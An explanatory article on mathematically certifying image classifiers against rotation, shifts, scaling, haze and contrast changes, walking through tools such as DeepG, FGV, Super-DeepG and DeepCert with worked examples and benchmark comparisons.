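# Certifying image classifiers against rotation, lighting, blur and other sensor conditions

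## What it means to certify a classifier against a transformation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "runway". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and developers mostly judge them by running them on test pictures and counting the right answers. To certify a classifier, the developer instead states a condition, for example that the camera may tilt by up to 10° to either side, and tries to prove mathematically that the label stays right under every tilt in that range, including tilts nobody has tested.

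The field grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. Rotation, blur and changes in lighting can occur without an attacker, since cameras tilt and lenses lose focus in ordinary use.

### Images, ranges and proofs

An image is stored as an array of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. Here each number lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The classifier h computes a score for every class from the array x and returns the class h(x) with the highest score.

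A *transformation* is a rule that changes a whole image according to a few parameters. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) writes it as φ(x, α), where x is the image and α is a single number for a rotation (the angle) or a pair of numbers for a joint change of brightness and contrast. The *parameter range* S is the set of values α may take, such as all angles from −10° to 10°. The *perturbation set* contains every image produced by applying the transformation to one recorded picture, the *reference image*, with α in S. For a rotation of a 224 × 224 colour image, this set is a curve in a space of 150,528 dimensions, because only the angle varies.

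A *certificate* is a proof of the statement

h(φ(x, α)) = y for all α in S,

where y is the correct label of x. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, gave a version of this definition under the name "local transformational robustness". Their version, like that of Li and colleagues, asks only that the label stay the same as for x. Correctness has to come on top, because a classifier that calls a truck a ship at every angle has a perfectly stable label.

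"Local" means that the certificate applies to one reference image. A second photograph of the same truck, taken a moment later, has its own perturbation set and needs its own proof. The reference image may already be tilted, hazy or blurred, and α is measured from that image. For a picture taken at a tilt of 7°, a range of ±10° therefore covers true tilts from −3° to 17°. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) also defines a "globally safe" classifier, one that passes for all inputs, but calls this much harder to achieve and verifies only the local property.

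A classifier's *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that have a certificate. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) tested a network on the first 100 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 74 of the unrotated pictures correctly, and 65 of those had a certificate covering every rotation between −10° and 10°. The network may still label the other nine correctly at every angle in that range. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, uses linear bounds (straight-line limits on each pixel's value), which enclose somewhat more than the perturbation set. If the network mislabels any image in that extra region, the proof fails.

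Certified accuracy is thus measured on a sample of test pictures. If those pictures resemble what the system will meet in use, 65% is a fair estimate of how often a new picture would be certifiable. It doesn't guarantee anything about a particular new picture, since nobody has run the verifier on it.

The certificates of Cohen and colleagues are *deterministic*, meaning they are certain to hold if the verifier is correct. Li and colleagues issue *probabilistic* certificates. They use randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and takes the majority answer. Because they estimate that majority from a sample, they accept a probability of at most 0.1% that a certificate is wrong, or at most half a false certificate on average over the 500 test pictures in each experiment. This error rate is acceptable for many purposes. But Cohen and colleagues, who work at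 Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA on recognising runways during landing, decided against smoothing because they require a deterministic guarantee.

### What testing leaves open

The case for proof is that classifiers can do badly under changes that look harmless, and a test can easily miss this. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) credit Fawzi and Frossard (2015) with first observing that small rotations and shifts fool networks on small images. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested a standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. The network labelled 76% of the untouched pictures correctly. They then tried a grid of 775 combinations of angle and shift on each picture, and the network labelled only 31%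 of the pictures correctly under every combination.

Much smaller changes can fool a classifier. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that shifting the whole image by one pixel, with no search for the worst shift, fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases. Networks have become more robust since, though how much depends on the measure. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested DINOv2, a network trained on a very large image collection. For about 38% of test images, some one-pixel shift changed which other image of the same class was nearest in the network's internal representation. The label changed for fewer than 7%. A user who needs only the label is therefore better off than the 38% figure suggests, but even 7% is a lot for a shift that no viewer could see.

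Engstrom and colleagues also compared ways of searching for failures. The usual attack follows the slope of the network's error towards worse parameter values. It left the ImageNet network's accuracy at 63%, so a tester who used only this attack would have reported twice the accuracy that the grid produced. Ten random tries per picture, a much cruder method, brought accuracy down to 48%. The slope-following search does worse because the error rises and falls many times over the range, and the search gets stuck at a low peak. Pei and colleagues saw the same with brightness, where trying every value found up to 64.8 times more failures than a slope-following search.

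The grid, with its angles 2° apart, does not settle the matter either. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the failing angles for 50 ImageNet pictures and found that a picture might fail at one angle, pass a little further on, and then fail again. Correct answers at 10° and 11° therefore do not guarantee a correct answer at 10.5°. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a one-degree rotation moves a point at the edge by almost two pixels, and one-pixel shifts were already enough to change some labels.

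The share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly across the whole range of a transformation is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under the best known attack. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of the pictures, and 37.8% withstood their attacks. For the other 7.4% that withstood the attacks, there is neither a proof nor a known failing angle.

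### Why a limit on pixel change does not fit

Most work on certification instead defines the allowed images by limiting how far the pixel values may change. The proof must cover all images within some distance of x. Researchers measure that distance either by the largest change in any one value or by the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Many verifiers already exist for such limits, so it would be convenient if a rotated or brightened image could count as one more image within the limit.

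A person barely notices a brightness shift of 0.1, but it changes all 150,528 values by 0.1 (as long as none reaches the ceiling of 1), so the Euclidean distance is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. A proof for all images within that distance would have to cover far more than brighter and darker versions of the picture. Turning a black square of 22 by 22 pixels fully white is a distance of only 38.1, so the proof would also have to cover some images in which a white patch hides the target. By comparison, some of Li and colleagues' certificates for rotation and brightness also allow arbitrary pixel changes, but only up to a Euclidean distance of 0.05.

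Limiting the largest change to any single pixel works no better when something in the image moves. If a sharp vertical edge between black and white shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel in one column jumps from 0 to 1. The limit would have to be 1, which allows every possible image, so no useful classifier could be certified for it.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio measured a distance of 17.16 between a handwritten digit and a brightened copy, and 16.02 between the same digit and a copy with random noise. Any distance limit wide enough to include the brightened copy, which plainly should keep its label, also includes the noisy one, where the right label is less clear.

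Protection against small pixel changes does not carry over to rotations either. Engstrom and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits that had been trained to resist such changes. Its accuracy under the grid of rotations and shifts fell to 1.2%, compared with 26% for an ordinary network. The perturbation set of a rotation has only one parameter but spans large distances in pixel values, while a pixel limit allows small changes in every direction, so a proof about one is of little use for the other.

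### From a finite list to a continuous range

Pei and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to cover a whole range in 2017, with a tool called VeriVis. A rotated pixel usually lands between the points of the pixel grid, and VeriVis rounds its position to the nearest point. As the angle grows, the image therefore stays the same until some pixel crosses the halfway line to the next grid point. This happens at a finite number of angles, and the image doesn't change between them. Running the classifier once for each of these angles gives a complete, deterministic proof for that reference image, without any knowledge of the network's inner workings.

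For rotations of at most 2° either way, Pei and colleagues count up to 95,496 angles to check for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and 225,552 for one of 299 by 299. Brightness needs about 200 values whatever the picture's size, because it changes only in whole steps on the stored scale from 0 to 255. With VGG-19, a large network of that period, the check took 714.5 seconds per reference image for rotation and 5 seconds for brightness. Combining two transformations multiplies their counts, so rotation together with brightness would give about 19 million pictures. At the reported 5.9 milliseconds per transformed picture, checking them would take about 31 hours for one reference image.

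Pei and colleagues tested another network, MobileNet, on 100,000 pictures, using four transformations with only three or four values each, including reflection and a smoothing filter. The network's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%. Even with so few values to check, only between 28.5% and 34.6% of the pictures kept their label at all of them, depending on the transformation.

Rounding positions leaves jagged edges, so image software usually uses *bilinear interpolation*, which takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the point where a transformed pixel comes from. Suppose the upper two have the values 0.2 and 0.6 and the lower two 0.4 and 1.0, and the point lies a quarter of the way to the right and halfway down. Each pixel's weight is its horizontal closeness to the point times its vertical closeness, where closeness is one minus the distance in pixels. The left-hand pixels get 0.75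 × 0.5 = 0.375 each and the right-hand ones 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 each, so the new value is 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.425. A slightly larger angle moves the point a little, which changes the weights a little.

With interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the rotation angle, so the possible rotated images no longer form a finite list. Interpolation also complicates proofs. Li and colleagues point out that rotating a picture twice by 15° gives a different result from rotating it once by 30°, because the first rotation has already mixed neighbouring pixels.

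A limit on how fast the picture can change takes the place of the list. Suppose a pixel's value can change by at most 0.5 per degree (its *Lipschitz constant*), and we compute the picture at every tenth of a degree. Every angle is then within 0.05° of a computed one, so the pixel's value is within 0.025 of its value there. A finite number of samples plus this margin covers every angle in the range. Cohen and colleagues use this step to correct their linear bounds, and Li and colleagues combine it with randomized smoothing.

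### From the formula to the sensor

All of these proofs apply to images that a formula produces from a reference image. An electro-optical camera forms its image from visible light, and an infrared camera from the heat that objects emit. An imaging radar sends out radio pulses and computes an image from the echoes. Conditions that degrade these images, such as haze, a vibrating mount or a slightly wrong focus, act on the light, heat or radio waves before the image is digitized.

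A certificate covers such a condition only as far as φ reproduces it. The difference between the picture from the formula and the picture that the sensor would have recorded is the *modelling error*, and it can make a correct proof useless. For example, some networks are designed to guarantee the same output after any cyclic shift, in which the column of pixels that leaves the picture on the right comes back in on the left. When a real camera turns slightly, new scenery enters at the edge instead. Shifman and Weiss shifted pictures by one pixel in this realistic way and found that the nearest match changed for about a tenth of the images and the label for nearly 3%, even though the network's guarantee for cyclic shifts was sound.

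For other conditions, it is hard to find a formula at all. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists weather among the variations that lack a tractable one. Pei and colleagues imitated fog by smoothing a fog-like mask and laying it over the picture, and they found hundreds of failures. Such failures are a useful warning. If the classifier had passed, the proof would have covered the mask, and would apply to real fog only as far as the mask resembles it.

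A sensor condition can therefore be certified only if an engineer can write it as a range of parameters in a formula that stays close to what the sensor does, and a verifier can finish the proof with a practical amount of computation. A buyer needs both to put such a range into the requirements for an imaging system.

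## Rotation and scaling bounded pixel by pixel: DeepG and its successors

As a picture rotates, each pixel changes value along its own curve, and these curves are too irregular for a verifier to handle directly. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) encloses each curve between two straight lines and gives the verifier those lines instead. Its tool, DeepG, covers rotation, shifts, scaling (enlarging or shrinking), shearing (slanting the picture sideways), changes in brightness and contrast, and combinations of these. Most later deterministic methods either compute such lines faster or replace them with something simpler or tighter. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses perspective change, which DeepG leaves out.

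### One pixel, step by step

Take one reference image and one pixel position, and let p(θ) be the value at that position after a rotation by the angle θ. DeepG needs a lower line Aθ + B that stays below p(θ) at every angle in the range, and an upper line that stays above it. The two calculations mirror each other, so the lower line is enough to follow here. Its gap to the curve is

r(θ) = p(θ) − (Aθ + B),

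and this gap must never be negative.

DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few angles. Among all lines that stay at or below these values, it picks the one with the smallest average gap to them. This is a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns A and B, and standard solvers find the exact optimum.

Balunović and colleagues give the example of one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, which can be rotated by any angle from 0° to 45°. At sampled angles of about 6°, 11°, 23°, 29° and 40°, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The solver returns a lower bound in the form of a line that starts at 1.07 at 0° and falls by about 0.016 per degree, touching the curve at the first and last sampled angles. The bound is guaranteed to hold only at the five sampled angles, and it fails at 0° because no pixel value can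 exceed 1.

To repair it, DeepG needs a limit on how fast the gap can change between samples, called the Lipschitz constant L. It finds this limit by differentiating the formula for p(θ) and evaluating the derivative over ranges of angles instead of single angles. The limit may be higher than the steepest slope that actually occurs, which makes the final line a little looser but still valid.

DeepG then lowers the line by a margin. Suppose the range has width w and we cut it into N equal pieces with midpoints m₁, …, m_N. No angle is further than w/2N from the nearest midpoint, so at every angle

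r(θ) ≥ min r(mᵢ) − L · w/(2N).

If the right-hand side is negative, lowering the line by that amount makes it valid everywhere.

With L = 0.5 per degree, a range of 1° and 250 pieces, each piece is 0.004° wide. Every angle is then within 0.002° of a midpoint, and the gap can change by at most 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 over that distance. If the smallest of the 250 computed gaps is −0.003, for example, the line is too high by 0.003 at that midpoint, and lowering it by 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.004 is enough for every angle in the range. The margin of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. These figures are realistic, because the largest constant that Cohen and colleagues used for their handwritten digits was 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree.

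DeepG repeatedly halves the piece with the worst limit, rather than using equal pieces, until the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen tolerance. For the pixel that rotates by up to 45°, with a tolerance of 0.02, this search gives an overshoot of 0.08. DeepG therefore lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.10, from 1.07 to 0.97.

### From the lines to a verdict

The verifier receives a pair of lines for every pixel and carries them through the network layer by layer. Weighted sums of pixels keep the bounds straight, because a weighted sum of lines is also a line. Between the sums, most of these networks set negative values to zero, which puts a kink in the line, so the verifier has to enclose the kinked function between new straight lines. In the last layer, it certifies the picture if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other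 class.

A verifier can prove much more if it tracks how its quantities depend on each other. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy network whose two scores are −2a for the wrong class and −a + b for the right one, where a lies between 0 and 0.5 and b between 0.125 and 0.875. If the verifier bounds each score separately, the wrong score ranges from −1 to 0 and the right one from −0.375 to 0.875. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the right class wins. But the right score minus the wrong one is a + b, which is at least 0.125, so the right class always wins.

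### Bounding each operation separately

The same loss of information can occur before the picture reaches the network. A program computes a rotated pixel with a chain of simple operations: a sine and a cosine, some products, four interpolation weights and a sum. Giving each operation its own lower and upper limit and combining the results needs no samples and no solver, but it can cause this loss.

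Suppose a point lies between two neighbouring pixels that both have the value 0.8, and rotation moves it anywhere from 40% to 60% of the way across. Interpolation returns 0.8 at every position, because the two weights always add up to 1. If we bound the weights separately, each lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the bounds allow any interpolated value from 0.64 to 0.96 because they ignore that one weight falls as the other rises. DeepG avoids this by fitting its linear bounds directly to the interpolated value.

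Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on a CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10° either way. It certified 87.8% of the pictures that the network labelled correctly, while interval limits, which give each pixel a constant lower and upper value, certified 28.4%. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 77% and zero. They also built a stronger method for comparison, which used sloping lines but still treated each operation separately. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, it certified 14% of the pictures and DeepG certified 90%, so sloping lines alone close only a small part of the gap between interval limits and DeepG.

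Separate limits for each pixel remain attractive because they take little computation. Semantify-NN, a tool that Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, expresses the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, so that an ordinary verifier can process everything together. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which exploits the fact that each pixel's source position and interpolation weights depend on the angle and the picture's size but not on its content. FGV computes them once, discards the zeros (typically over 99% of the entries) and reuses the rest for any number of pictures on a graphics processor (GPU). On an MNIST network that Yang and colleagues trained for the purpose, FGV needed 0.00045 seconds per picture for rotations of up to 30°. DeepG took 19 seconds on the same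 machine, but it ran on a different network and could not use the GPU.

### Splitting the range

All of these tools can split a range into sections and verify each one separately. Rotations between −30° and 30° might be split into 60 sections of 1°, and the picture is certified if all 60 proofs succeed. Each section has its own lines and its own run of the verifier, unlike the 250 pieces in the example above, which are only used to calculate a margin.

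A curve is nearly straight over a narrow section, so a pair of lines can lie close to it. Where the curve bends smoothly, halving the section's width cuts the gap between the lines to about a quarter but only halves the height of an interval. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, DeepG certified 86 of 100 MNIST pictures with sections of 6°. With sections of 1°, it certified 98, which was every picture the network labelled correctly, but the time per picture rose from 48 to 211 seconds.

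Interval methods need much narrower sections than this. To match FGV's certified accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network, Cohen and colleagues divided the range from −10° to 10° into 1,600 sections for their line-based tool, while FGV needed 100,000. FGV can handle that many because each section takes very little computation. When several parameters vary at once, the total number of sections is the product of the numbers for each parameter.

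Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, object to splitting because every section requires another call to the verifier, and the most precise verifiers are slow. Their method, PWL, bounds the curve from below with two lines instead of one, using whichever is higher at a given angle, and from above with two more. A single verifier call can then cover a wide range with tighter bounds. This works best for a curve with one sharp bend. If the curve rises and falls many times, the two lines become nearly parallel and the second adds little.

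On 50 MNIST pictures, with rotations of up to 10° and no splitting, PWL raised the share certified for a small convolutional network from 20% to 48%. With splitting, the benefit nearly disappears. For rotations of up to 30° split into ten sections, DeepG had certified 87.8% of the correctly classified pictures. Batten and colleagues certified 90.8% with single lines and a more precise verifier, and 92.9% with PWL, so the better verifier added more than the second line did. For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, the verifier added 10.8 percentage points and the second line added 1.

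Whether to split therefore depends mainly on how long a verifier call takes. On the MNIST test, the published PWL result corresponds to 91 of 100 pictures certified, at 28.3 seconds each. Cohen and colleagues certified 98, at 0.40 seconds each, using single lines, 1° sections and a fast verifier. They could not run PWL themselves, so the times come from different machines, but the difference in the number of pictures certified does not depend on the hardware.

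### Training a network so that it can be certified

How a developer trains the network can matter as much as the choice of verifier. Balunović and colleagues trained one MNIST architecture in several ways and tried to certify it for shifts of up to two pixels. After ordinary training, DeepG certified 12% of the pictures. When the training pictures included shifted copies, the share rose to 46.5%. Random attacks succeeded on 4%, so about half the pictures were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Adding adversarial pixel noise during training raised the certified share to 77%, with 99.1% accuracy on unshifted pictures. The noise probably helps because the space between the two lines acts like a small uncertainty in each pixel, which a network trained with noise can tolerate.

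Yang and colleagues went a step further and included the proof itself in the training. Their method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), draws a random angle θ for each batch of pictures and minimizes

κ · (error at θ) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case error on [θ − ν, θ + ν]).

FGV supplies the worst case, meaning the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for all others. The width ν is tiny because the aim is to make narrow sections provable all along the range. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 so that the network first learns to classify. DeepG would be far too slow for this training, which requires new limits at every step.

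For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, the resulting network labelled 80.5% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly and FGV certified 63.2%. The comparable network from Balunović and colleagues had an accuracy of 71.2%, and DeepG certified 65% of a sample of 100 pictures. CGT also reached 65% on that sample. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is better to train a network for certification and then use a crude, fast verifier than to apply a precise verifier to an ordinary network. This is convincing for CIFAR-10, but it doesn't help someone who has to certify an existing network.

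In their autonomous-driving test, a network predicts a steering angle from a road scene instead of a class. The proof bounds how far that angle can change when the picture is rotated by up to 2° either way. With ordinary training, the certified range of steering angles was 180° wide on average, which covers everything from hard left to hard right. With CGT, it was 5.43° wide. The average error in the worst certified case was 8.05°, compared with 5.36° on unrotated pictures. An ordinary network with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) was slightly more accurate, at 4.85°, but had practically no certificate. Each certificate took about a tenth of a second to compute and covers a single picture. A guarantee about where the car ends up would also require a model of the vehicle and the road.

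### Searching for the worst case

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a tool that searches the transformation parameters directly instead of bounding pixel values with lines. Using only the network's output scores for transformed pictures, it looks for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that gives the correct class the smallest lead over the other classes. It divides the parameter range into thirds, tests the centre of each part, and continues with the parts that are still large or whose centre gave a small lead.

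GeoRobust's search is guaranteed to find the true worst case if the network's scores have a finite Lipschitz constant and the search runs long enough. Many standard networks have a finite constant, but nobody knows how long to search without a reliable value for it, and computing the exact constant of a neural network is intractable in general. (DeepG needs a constant only for the pixel values, which follow a known formula.) In practice, GeoRobust stops at a limit on queries or depth. It then estimates the constant from the steepest slope between the points it has tried and uses that estimate to derive a lower bound on the score. If the score drops more steeply somewhere between those points, the bound is wrong. Engstrom and colleagues found failures in narrow gaps of this kind, between angles that passed.

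A positive result from GeoRobust is therefore strong evidence but not a certificate in the sense used here. The tool still has two advantages over DeepG. It handles large ImageNet networks in a few seconds per picture, and when it finds a failure, it returns the angle, shift and scale that caused it, whereas a failed DeepG proof gives the developer no indication of where to look.

### Super-DeepG

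In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA released Super-DeepG, which uses the same mathematics as DeepG but reworks the slow steps so that a GPU can process all pixels at once.

The main change is to the first line. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best lower line always touches at least one sampled value. If it touched none, raising it slightly would reduce the average gap while keeping it below all the samples. It is therefore enough to find the best line through each sample in turn.

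A line through a given sample is determined by its slope. For the line to stay below the other samples, its slope must be at most the smallest slope from the given sample to any sample on its right, and at least the largest slope to any sample on its left. If no slope meets both conditions, no lower line passes through that sample. Otherwise, the best slope is always at one end of the permitted range. Super-DeepG calculates these candidate lines directly and keeps the one with the smallest average gap.

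In the example from Balunović and colleagues, the slopes from the first sample (0.98 at 6°) to the other four are all negative. The solver found the line with the lowest slope, about −0.016 per degree, which runs to the last sample (0.44 at 40°). The third sample (0.92 at 23°) lies above the line between its neighbours, so no lower line can touch it. Ten samples per section are enough in practice, since more brought no noticeable gain.

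To compute the margin, Super-DeepG replaces the repeated halving with the equal pieces described above and evaluates them all in one pass. With enough pieces, the result is at least as tight as DeepG's. The finished lines form an extra first layer of the network, and auto_LiRPA, an existing open-source verifier, then verifies the extended network.

Cohen and colleagues compared the two tools on the first 100 test pictures from each collection, using networks that Balunović and colleagues had trained. Each row of the table is a separate test with a different network, so the accuracy on untransformed pictures varies between rows.

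| Test (100 pictures) | Correct before transformation | DeepG: certified, time per picture | Super-DeepG: certified, time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98 | 98, 210.72 s | 98, 0.40 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel both ways | 99 | 98, 460.93 s | 98, 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74 | 65, 2,389.70 s | 65, 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79 | 69, 248.13 s | 75, 0.83 s |
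| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72 | 69, 278.29 s | 69, 0.71 s |

Super-DeepG is 526 times faster than DeepG in the first row and 315 times faster in the third, partly because of the hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a Tesla V100 GPU, while DeepG, which cannot use a GPU for this work, ran on a 20-core processor. Cohen and colleagues say their DeepG times are longer than the original ones because they used a slower processor and a software container. Yang and colleagues had timed DeepG at 78 seconds per picture for the same CIFAR-10 rotations and the same 65%. Compared with that time, Super-DeepG is about ten times faster, or about forty times faster if it uses only ten samples per section, which cuts its time to 1.90 seconds without losing a certificate. This is still a substantial improvement, but a factor of 300 is unlikely on equal terms.

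With a sample of 100 pictures, a result of 65 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 55% to 74%. This uncertainty affects the comparison between the two tools less, because both used the same pictures.

FGV does poorly on these networks, which were trained without CGT. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, the share of images it certifies rises as the sections shrink but levels off at 23%, and making the sections another ten times narrower only raises the time from 44 to 443 seconds. This plateau is odd, because interval bounds should become exact as a section shrinks to a single angle. Cohen and colleagues do not explain it. On networks that Yang and colleagues trained with CGT, the two tools perform about equally on CIFAR-10 (63% of 10,000 images, in about a second each), and FGV is much faster on MNIST.

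The largest pictures in these tests come from TinyImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs in 200 classes. Cohen and colleagues used an existing network not trained for rotations. It labelled 59 of the first 100 test pictures correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18 of them for rotations of up to 5°, in 3.73 seconds each. FGV certified 10 before it ran out of memory. Super-DeepG certified only one more picture than FGV for scaling by up to 2% (36 against 35) and for shearing by up to 2% (48 against 47).

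The CGT network for TinyImageNet rotations labelled only 26% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, and both tools certified 13%. The ordinary network did better on both accuracy and certification here, although the small sample makes the comparison of 18% certified with 13% uncertain. Neither network's results would satisfy a buyer, and TinyImageNet pictures are also much smaller than those from a real sensor. For full ImageNet pictures, the published rotation certificates rely on smoothing and are probabilistic.

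### A stored picture, rotated by software

DeepG and Super-DeepG certify what the classifier does when a program rotates a stored image. A real camera tilted by the same angle would record a different image.

This is clearest at the corners. When a program rotates a square picture, parts of the frame have no source pixels, and these tools fill them with black. This affects about 7% of the picture at 10° and about 15% at 30°. A tilted camera would record scenery there. The problem doesn't show up on MNIST, because its digits already have a black background. For photographs, the proof covers pictures with black corners, which no camera produces, instead of the pictures a tilted camera would take. Yang and colleagues describe how to fill the corners with repeated border pixels instead, by enlarging the picture before rotating it and then cropping it back to size. A developer who has recorded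 more of the scene than the classifier needs could use the same procedure with the real surroundings, which would largely remove this error.

Interpolation adds a smaller difference between rotating a picture and tilting the camera. Rotating a picture by 5° softens it slightly, since each new pixel is an average of up to four old ones, while a camera tilted by 5° takes a picture at full sharpness. This softening could matter for a target only a few pixels across.

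Shrinking a picture unevenly before rotating it can also distort the angle. In the driving test, Yang and colleagues shrink each picture by a factor of 4.2 vertically and 3.2 horizontally before it enters the network, and they appear to rotate the shrunken picture. In the original proportions, a 2° rotation would then tilt the horizon by about 2.7° and a lamp post by about 1.5°, whereas a rolling camera tilts both by the same angle. Rotating the picture before shrinking it would avoid this.

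Scaling has a similar limitation. Enlarging a stored picture by 2% stretches its existing pixels, whereas a camera that moves closer records finer detail and enlarges nearby objects more than distant ones.

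## Haze, blur and lighting in optical images: formulas and learned models

Haze is easier to certify than rotation because every object stays where it is and only its colour changes. Particles in the air scatter light on its way to the camera, so colours fade and a pale veil covers the scene. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model this by mixing every pixel value x with a fixed haze colour C:

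x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

The parameter ε represents haze density. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 every pixel has the colour C.

### Haze as a layer in front of the network

A dark green pixel might have the values 0.2 for red, 0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, and a light grey haze might have 0.8 for all three. At ε = 0.3, the new red value is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Green becomes 0.59 and blue 0.31. The difference between green and blue shrinks from 0.4 to 0.28, or 70% of its original size, and the difference between any two pixels shrinks by the same factor.

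The formula can also be written as x′ = x + ε(C − x). For one reference image, x and C are fixed, so each pixel value changes linearly with ε. The red value above starts at 0.2 and rises with a slope of 0.6. A linear layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, so a layer with the single input ε, the weights C − x and the constants x produces the hazy picture. If we put this layer in front of the classifier, we can check whether the label is right for every ε between 0 and 0.3, with one number as the input instead of the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour picture.

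The layer computes the formula exactly, so it avoids the gap that DeepG's linear bounds leave around a curve. Any looseness comes from how the verifier handles the classifier.

Paterson and colleagues pass the same equations to an existing verifier, Marabou, as constraints instead of as a layer. Marabou then searches the range of ε for a value at which some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists.

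Unlike rotations, two applications of haze also combine into one. If the reference image already has a haze of 0.2 and the formula adds 0.3, the result is the same as adding a haze of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 to a clear image. But the range only covers thicker haze, so the certificate does not apply to the same scene on a clearer day.

### What DeepCert found

Paterson and colleagues trained six networks on CIFAR-10 and six on a collection of German traffic signs with seven different speed limits. The images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 82% to 99% on the signs.

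Most of Paterson and colleagues' results come from tests. A binary search starts at ε = 0.5 and halves the interval until it has located a change of label to within 0.002. They attempted proofs only for haze, using the two smallest networks and 30 images for each dataset.

On the traffic signs, the proofs and the search agreed for all 30 pictures. On CIFAR-10, they disagreed about a picture of a truck. The search found the first failure at ε = 0.365, but Marabou found that the network already classifies the truck as an automobile at 0.0723. The network makes the same error at 0.15 but classifies the truck correctly at 0.18. Binary search assumes that a network that fails in thin haze will also fail in thicker haze, and here that assumption made the safe range look five times as wide as it was.

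The results also confirm that a network's resistance to small pixel changes is a poor guide to its resistance to haze. For one traffic sign, changes of 0.002 per pixel were enough to make either of the small networks misclassify it. But one network still classified the sign correctly up to a haze of 0.451, and the other only up to 0.225.

In the tests, the network that was best on clear pictures of signs did worse than a similar one when ε was above about 0.7. Another network did fairly well with haze but badly with changes in contrast. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system could switch networks as the haze thickens. The system would then have to measure haze, and each network would need certificates for the haze levels at which it is used.

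One of the seven signs kept its label in both of the larger convolutional networks even at ε = 1, where the sign is no longer visible, because the networks happen to assign a blank picture to that class. Under the usual definition, such an image could be certified for the whole range, so whoever sets the range should end it while a person can still recognise the target.

### How well the formula matches real haze

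Paterson and colleagues assume that haze is uniform across the picture and acknowledge that realistic haze needs a more complex model. The main difficulty is that haze obscures distant objects more than near ones. If 50 metres of hazy air let 70% of the light through, 500 metres let through 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A truck 50 metres away should then have an ε of 0.3 and trees 500 metres away an ε of 0.97, but the formula gives both the same value. It suits a camera that looks straight down from a great height much better than one that looks along a road. A developer who knows the distance of every pixel could calculate each ε from a single haze density, but the pixel values would then follow curves as the density changed, and the verifier would need linear bounds again.

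The formula also mixes the wrong quantities if we apply it to ordinary image files. Cameras usually store brightness on a curved scale, roughly the light's intensity to the power of 1/2.2, whereas haze mixes the light itself. For the red value in the example, mixing the intensities and converting back gives 0.49 instead of 0.38. A developer can avoid this error by applying the formula to raw sensor values, provided the classifier works on those.

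Paterson and colleagues tested contrast changes but did not prove robustness to them. Their formula is (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The division makes it nonlinear in ε, but substituting c = 1/(1 − ε) gives 0.5 + c(x − 0.5), which is linear in c. Most of these networks already use an operation that sets negative numbers to zero. Applying it to a value v and to v − 1, then subtracting the second result from the first, limits v to the range from 0 to 1. A few layers can therefore also represent contrast changes exactly, if the developer states the range in terms of c.

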